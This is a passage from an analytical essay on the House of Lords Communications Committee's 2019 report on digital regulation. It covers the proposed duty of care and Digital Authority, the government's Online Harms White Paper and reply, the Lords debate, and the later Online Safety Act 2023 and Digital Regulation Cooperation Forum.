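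The committee replied to Bernal mainly by citing All Rise, a group campaigning against online abuse, which argued that abuse also suppresses speech because its victims stop posting. This is a good reason not to treat inaction as neutral, but it does not answer Bernal's point, since a platform could fail to stop the abuse and still delete lawful posts. The committee's proposal for appeals is a more direct answer. The committee also accepted that wrongly removing a post can infringe freedom of expression, and it declined to recommend strict liability, which would make platforms responsible even for illegal content they did not know about.

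The Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, was concerned about how new liability for content would affect competition. Large platforms can afford lawyers, moderators and filtering software, but small ones often cannot, so the liability could strengthen the companies that Parliament most wanted to restrain. The society also expected hosting companies to move their servers out of Britain in response.

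The committee partly addressed the point about competition. It cited Woods and Perrin's view that a competent regulator would treat small firms proportionately, and a call from Northumbria University researchers for tailored rules or guidance for community groups. It also described Australia's e-Safety Commissioner, whose scheme was mandatory for the largest platforms and voluntary for smaller ones. But it put none of these protections into the recommendation. The threshold of a million users would have reassured the Internet Society more than a promise of proportionality. Woods and Perrin supported that promise by citing the official Regulators' Code, under which regulators should consider the size of a business, but acknowledged in a footnote that the code did not apply to Ofcom.

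Other witnesses doubted that new law was needed. Writing for the University of Nottingham's Horizon Digital Economy Research Institute, McAuley, Koene and Urquhart (2018) argued in *To Regulate or Not* that the internet "is already regulated" and asked for someone to enforce the existing rules. The committee cited Horizon on other matters and credited Microsoft with a similar argument. It agreed that enforcement was poor, but replied that no regulator was responsible for user-generated content and that much of the harm was legal. This reply is reasonable, and McAuley and colleagues accepted that Parliament should update rules that proved inadequate.

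Horizon differed more sharply from Woods and Perrin on messaging. It thought that services carrying private messages within a closed group should not even be allowed to moderate them. The committee limited the duty to openly accessible content, which put it closer to Horizon's position than to the January revision, though it did not say that this was the reason for its wording.

### The Digital Authority

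In its final chapter, the committee turned from social media to regulation as a whole. More than a dozen regulators had some responsibility for the digital world, and the committee found both overlaps and gaps between them. It had already recommended more powers for Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority, and it now proposed a Digital Authority to co-ordinate the regulators.

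The Authority would continually review regulation and recommend new powers where it found gaps. A centre of expertise within it would look out for emerging risks, and regulators could borrow the Authority's expert investigators for particular cases. The Authority would help regulators apply the law in line with the ten principles, and keep Parliament and the government informed about new technology. It would also survey and educate the public, deal with the technology industry and with regulators abroad, and ensure that human rights and children's rights were upheld.

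The Authority's board would include the chief executives of the relevant regulators and independent members, one of whom would be the chair. The Authority would report to a Cabinet Office minister and, every quarter, to Parliament. A new joint committee of both Houses would regularly question it about whether regulators had enough powers and resources.

The House of Lords Communications Committee cited Denham, Ofcom and Doteveryone for the idea of an overarching body. Denham had suggested a body that would look out for new trends and help regulators to co-ordinate. Ofcom's Teh saw "real attractions" in the idea. In October 2018, Doteveryone had proposed an Office for Responsible Technology to strengthen regulators, inform the public and policy-makers, and help people find redress. Its chief executive, Rachel Coldicutt, had told the committee in May that year that Britain needed an independent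 body that understood technology and that people could turn to. The committee kept most of this but did not ask its Authority to help individuals find redress.

Woods and Perrin do not appear in the chapter. They had proposed no body of this kind in either version of their plan.

#### Co-ordinating or instructing

The committee wanted the Authority both to "co-ordinate" regulators and to "instruct" them, which are very different powers. A co-ordinator might bring Ofcom and the Information Commissioner together to agree which should investigate an app that collects children's data, whereas a body with power to instruct could order one of them to investigate.

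The cited witnesses had supported the milder power. Teh told the House of Lords Communications Committee that a "facilitating body" could help Ofcom with its digital skills, and suggested that the government's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation might fill part of this role. He also described existing arrangements, including an agreement with the Competition and Markets Authority on sharing information and deciding who should lead on certain cases.

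The committee limited instructions to "specific problems or areas", so it may have meant only that the Authority could set priorities while each regulator made its own decisions. But it did not say what would happen if a regulator refused, lacked the money or thought an instruction conflicted with its statutory duties. The board's membership makes this more awkward, because the chief executives would be giving instructions to one another and to themselves.

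#### Independent, but answerable to a minister

The committee said the Authority should be "politically impartial and independent of the Government". It also wanted the Authority to work at the heart of government, report to a minister and have oversight "at the highest level". The Authority could report to a minister and remain independent if reporting meant explaining what it had done, but not if the minister could tell it what to do. The committee did not specify which it meant or who would appoint the chair.

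The risk is greater because the Authority could instruct regulators, so a minister with influence over it could indirectly press Ofcom about what people may say online. Woods and Perrin had not even wanted ministers to choose which companies the duty covered. Coldicutt had also been uneasy about leaving regulation to the government, partly because she thought its own approach to the internet needed scrutiny. The quarterly reports and the joint committee would have let Parliament see some interference, but only after it had happened.

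### Did the committee endorse the Carnegie model?

In *written evidence (DAD0087)* submitted to a later parliamentary inquiry in December 2019, Carnegie UK Trust said that the committee had "endorsed the Carnegie model". It described the model as a duty on platform operators, enforced by Ofcom, to take reasonably practicable steps to prevent reasonably foreseeable harm arising from the operation of their platforms.

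The claim is nearly right by that short description. The committee recommended a statutory duty covering the design and running of services, chose Ofcom to enforce it, and cited no other witness as the source of the idea. It did not adopt the tests of foreseeability and practicability or propose others.

The claim goes too far as a description of the full plan. The House of Lords Communications Committee did not recommend the harm reduction cycle or Woods and Perrin's list of harms, and it gave Ofcom a role in individual appeals that is hard to reconcile with their approach. It named the ten principles and the Digital Authority, not the duty of care, as the two "key ideas" that had shaped its report. Carnegie called the government's plan of April 2019 "a variant of the Carnegie model", which would have described the committee's recommendation more accurately too.

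## How the government received the report

Thirty days after the House of Lords Communications Committee reported, the government published its own plan for a duty of care in a White Paper, a document in which ministers set out a policy before they draft a bill. Jeremy Wright, the Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announced it to the House of Commons on 8 April 2019, according to the official record of the sitting, Hansard's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019). The committee published the government's formal reply to its report on 15 May, and the Lords debated the report on 12 June.

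The government replied six days after the two-month target, but peers were used to much longer waits. Hansard (2019) records that Baroness McIntosh of Hudnall, a committee member, thanked ministers for responding promptly. Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, speaking for the Labour opposition, also thought the reply "unusually prompt", though he found it defensive.

### The White Paper's duty of care

In the UK Government's *Online Harms White Paper* (2019), Wright and the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, proposed a statutory duty on companies to take reasonable steps to keep their users safe, enforced by an independent regulator. This matched the committee's recommendation, and the government also settled several points the committee had left open.

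The Online Harms White Paper listed three groups of harms: those with clear definitions, such as terrorist content and child sexual abuse; those without, such as cyberbullying and disinformation; and children's exposure to legal material such as pornography. The duty of care therefore covered illegal content, and companies would face stricter requirements for it than for legal content. The duty would also protect people who did not use the service.

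The government wanted the duty of care to cover any company that let people share or find user-generated content, or interact with each other online. This included search engines, file-hosting sites and messaging services, although the regulator could not make companies scan private channels. The committee, by contrast, had limited its proposed duty to content that the public could openly access.

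The regulator would write codes of practice explaining how to fulfil the duty. A company could depart from a code if it showed that its own method worked at least as well. The regulator could also require annual reports on how much harmful content a service carried and what the company was doing about it. This requirement resembles the measuring stage of the harm reduction cycle.

The clearest disagreement with the committee was over Ofcom, because the government asked the public whether the regulator should be a new or an existing body. In *The Online Harms White Paper*, a response for Carnegie published on 18 June, Woods, Perrin and Walsh (2019) called the failure to name a regulator "a significant weakness". They argued that a new body would need years to build the reputation that would make companies take it seriously, while Ofcom could begin work as a "shadow" regulator before Parliament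 passed the law. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee had wanted Ofcom in place, with powers, by October 2019.

Woods and colleagues welcomed the White Paper but thought the government had not explained clearly why platforms were responsible. In their view, companies owe a duty because their design choices affect what people post and how it spreads. The government had instead organised its draft codes around 11 types of content and put too much weight on taking material down. A company would have to decide which type a post belonged to before it knew which code applied. Woods and colleagues contrasted this with an employer who sees a loose floorboard and does not need to know whether someone will break a leg or twist an ankle before fixing it.

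They also objected to letting the Home Secretary approve codes about speech, even for terrorism and child abuse, where the government wanted that power. They thought excluding economic harm was a mistake, because online fraud and scams were Britain's largest category of property crime.

Their criticism of the codes is persuasive. A company that follows a code about self-harm images by deleting them faster may never examine the recommendation system that shows them to teenagers. The government mentioned "safety by design", and Wright told a Commons committee in May that companies would be held to the duty itself rather than to the codes, but companies' lawyers would probably still read the codes first.

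### The formal reply

The government called the committee's recommendations "closely aligned with the Government's approach", according to the law firm Wiggin's summary of the reply, *Government responds to House of Lords Communications Committee’s report*. That was true of the duty of care, but the government disagreed with several other recommendations or was non-committal about them, as the debate and the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *Regulating UK Digital Services* (2019), show.

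| The committee's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Duty of care | Agreed, and pointed to the White Paper |
| Digital Authority | Would "carefully consider" it |
| Ten principles for regulation | Said they were aligned with its own principles |
| Annual statements of the behavioural data companies hold | Refused, because companies already had to publish privacy notices |
| Records of the time people spend on a service | Not accepted, for lack of evidence that screen use causes harm |
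| Public interest test for mergers involving large amounts of data | No commitment; still considering options |
| Labels for platforms, like film classifications | No clear answer |

In response to the recommendation for a Digital Authority, the government said its Digital Charter would provide co-ordination. The charter was a programme of digital policy work run from Wright's department. In the debate, McIntosh read out parts of the reply, in which ministers accepted the need for a "coordinated and coherent approach" and said they would bring companies, regulators and civil society together to find solutions "where possible". They added that merging regulators' functions, or restructuring the regulators more broadly, "could" help. McIntosh stressed the words "where possible" and "could", and called the response to this recommendation "a bit lukewarm".

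Reed Smith reported that the government would set up a central body to co-ordinate internet regulation and enforce the duty of care. This seems to be a misreading, because the passages McIntosh quoted contain no promise of a co-ordinating body, and the regulator in the White Paper had a different role.

### The debate of 12 June

The Lords debated the report for a little over two hours on a motion to "take note" of it, which did not commit the government to anything. Most speakers who mentioned the duty of care welcomed it, so they spent more time on the Digital Authority.

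Lord Gilbert, the committee's chairman, argued that the government was handling each problem separately. Several reviews had recommended new regulators, and carrying out their proposals one at a time could make regulation more fragmented. He wanted "co-ordination, not proliferation, of regulators". He also thought a body that looked ahead for risks would make regulation more proportionate, because it could work with companies while they were designing their products.

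Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a former chief executive of the telecoms company TalkTalk, drew on her business career to argue that a traditional company learning to work digitally needs to bring its digital specialists into one team, at least for a time, because they are scarce and the issues overlap. The committee had cited a similar proposal from Doteveryone, where she had recently been a trustee. She also feared that the Digital Charter was too close to politics and too easy for lobbyists to capture. Wright's department, she said, was "poacher and gamekeeper" because it had to attract investment from technology companies and also protect people from them.

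Baroness Kidron, a committee member, saw the same conflict and gave the example of the "kids' code", the Information Commissioner's draft rules for online services that children use. The Internet Association, which represented Facebook, Google and others, wanted the code to cover only services aimed at children. Kidron said this would leave out YouTube and Instagram, which millions of children used. The association also wanted to define children as under-13s, although the Data Protection Act 2018 set the age at 18.

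This is good evidence of lobbying, but it does not show that a Digital Authority would have resisted the lobbying better. Lord McNally, a Liberal Democrat who had helped scrutinise the bill that created Ofcom, pointed out that any authority would need a parent department. The committee had suggested the Cabinet Office, which would at least have avoided the conflict that Harding and Kidron described.

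Lord Vaux of Harrowden wanted a Digital Authority to make sure that problems involving more than one regulator were not missed. He gave the example of Google, which he said collected data through its browser and phone software as well as its advertising tools. Whether users had properly consented was a matter for the Information Commissioner, while Google's dual role as software provider and advertising company was one for the Competition and Markets Authority.

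McNally was the most sceptical speaker on this point. The thought of another regulator set "alarm bells ringing" for him, and he worried about a "plethora of codes and regulators". He did not dismiss the idea, and said that any such body would need enough weight to deal with very large companies. He also remarked that "give it to Ofcom" was starting to look like the answer to every problem. He wanted the government to publish a draft bill so that a committee of both Houses could examine the details.

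Lord Gordon of Strathblane, who had sat on the committee, may have given the sceptics more reason to worry when he imagined an authority powerful enough to tell the health service, or even the Treasury, what to do. The report proposed that the Authority should instruct regulators, not government departments. Such a different description from a committee member suggests that the committee had not settled what it meant by "instruct".

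#### Principles and borders

Stevenson compared the committee's ten principles with the government's six and found that the government's list omitted accountability, transparency, democratic accountability, and proportionality and evidence. He accepted that the government might have used these words elsewhere, and the White Paper did call for a culture of "transparency, trust and accountability" and promise a proportionate regulator. The omission matters more outside online safety, because the committee wanted its principles to guide all digital regulation, including data protection and competition, which the White Paper's duty of care would not cover.

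Lord Maxton, a Labour peer, rejected the whole project. He said that a country the size of the UK could not regulate an international network, that too much regulation would stifle innovation, and that companies would move elsewhere. He also thought the committee had focused on the internet's harms and neglected its benefits, such as online banking. Lord Inglewood, a former chairman of the committee, partly agreed, noting that the report barely addressed regulation across borders.

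Maxton was right that a British regulator would struggle to punish a company with no staff or assets in the country, and the government was consulting on that problem. But this does not make national regulation impossible. Germany was already applying its own law to the largest American platforms, and McNally cited the EU's data protection rules as proof that countries could agree on common standards.

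#### The minister's answer

Hansard's *Regulating in a Digital World (Communications Committee Report)* (2019) records Lord Ashton of Hyde's reply for the government. He said ministers agreed with the committee that a duty of care was "an effective response", but did not say who should enforce it. He assured Gilbert that the duty would not apply to journalism, and called the proposal for film-style labels "an interesting idea" that the government would include in its consultation.

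Ashton also said that any monitoring the duty required would be lawful under the e-Commerce Directive. Woods and colleagues were less confident. They noted that the government seemed to expect companies to look for several types of harmful content before anyone reported it, but had not properly explained how companies could do this without general monitoring.

On the Digital Authority, Ashton agreed that regulators needed co-ordination but thought the government should lead it. The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body, would do some of the work of looking ahead. When Ashton repeated that ministers were carefully considering the Authority, Stevenson's expression prompted him to insist that they really were. Stevenson replied that this "did not seem to advance the argument very much". Ashton then explained that he was worried about how long it would take to set up a completely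 new body, because some of the harms needed immediate attention.

The need for speed was a weak reason to reject the Authority. The committee had not proposed that the Authority enforce the duty of care, so Parliament could have passed the duty first and created the Authority later. Speed was a much better reason to choose Ofcom straight away, but the government was still consulting on that choice.

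### How far the report changed government policy

The White Paper cannot have originated with the committee's report. According to another law firm's note, RPC's *House of Lords Communications Committee* (2019), the government had already promised new laws and a White Paper in its response to the consultation on its internet safety green paper. That response dates from May 2018, the month Woods and Perrin sent the committee their evidence. Two departments could hardly have devised and agreed a plan of about 100 pages in the 30 days after the committee reported.

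The report might still have influenced the final draft of the White Paper. McNally told the Lords that the government had acknowledged that some of the committee's recommendations influenced it. He did not say which recommendations, or where the government had acknowledged this, and Ashton spoke only of agreement and alignment.

The White Paper resembles Carnegie's proposals more closely than the committee's recommendation. The government extended the duty of care to cover non-users, included messaging services and considered letting selected organisations bring "super-complaints" to the regulator. Woods and Perrin had proposed versions of all three in their January 2019 revision, and none was in the committee's recommendation. Officials may have thought of some of these measures independently, but the overlap makes it likely that they had read Carnegie's work directly.

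Ministers did not adopt the Digital Authority, the labels or the ten principles, which were the committee's own additions. They did agree with the committee that the regulator should check whether companies enforced their own terms of use, but they had other reasons for this. In the government's earlier consultation, only 41 per cent of respondents thought social media companies took their reports of harmful behaviour seriously.

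Woods and Perrin had other ways to reach ministers. According to Carnegie UK's *Submission to Lords Communications and Digital Committee Enquiry into Digital Regulation* (2021), the Commons Science and Technology Committee also endorsed their model. That committee reported at the end of January 2019, more than five weeks before the Lords. Carnegie also lists support from the children's charity NSPCC, the Children's Commissioner and the Royal Society for Public Health. The government could therefore have learned about the duty of care from many people besides Lord Gilbert's committee. However, the list does not prove that ministers listened to these supporters, and Carnegie had an interest in presenting its work as influential.

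The report probably made an existing policy easier for ministers to defend, because a cross-party committee had examined the duty of care for almost a year and supported it. Harding said that calling for regulation had long been "quite a lonely place", and she was pleased to see a consensus forming.

### What became of the recommendations

Carnegie published a draft bill in December 2019. In January 2020 McNally, with Carnegie's support, introduced a shorter bill that would have required Ofcom to prepare recommendations for regulating online harms. The bill did not become law, but in February the government said it was inclined to appoint Ofcom as the regulator. It confirmed the choice in December 2020, 21 months after the committee had asked for a regulator.

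The Online Safety Act 2023 sets out a series of specific duties instead of the single general duty that Carnegie UK had proposed, although the title of its third part uses the phrase "duties of care". Services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and services that children are likely to use must protect them from certain legal material. Some of the largest services must also give adults tools to control what they see. In 2022 ministers removed planned duties concerning legal content that is harmful to adults. An adult who receives lawful abuse from hundreds of accounts may therefore get better filters, but the company has no general duty to reduce the abuse. Ofcom has been able to enforce the duties on illegal content since March 2025 and those on protecting children since July 2025.

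The Digital Authority was never set up. In July 2020 Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority formed the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in April 2021. The forum is voluntary and cannot give its members orders. When the committee, by then renamed, asked about its proposal in 2021, Carnegie UK said it was "strongly against" creating new bodies because this would distract the government and disrupt existing regulators.

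In *Digital regulation* (2021), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the forum a small step in the right direction. It admitted that a shortage of skilled people might make the original Authority hard to achieve in the short term. Instead, it wanted Parliament to turn the forum into a statutory Digital Regulation Board, with an independent chair and the power to settle conflicts by directing its members. The committee also repeated its call for a joint committee of both Houses.

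The government agreed in March 2022 that regulators should work together more closely, according to WiredGov's *Government responds to Committee’s report on digital regulation* (2022). But it would not accept the board. Hansard's *Digital Regulation* (2022) records a minister telling the Lords in July that a body with power to direct other regulators would complicate the system and confuse people about who was accountable.
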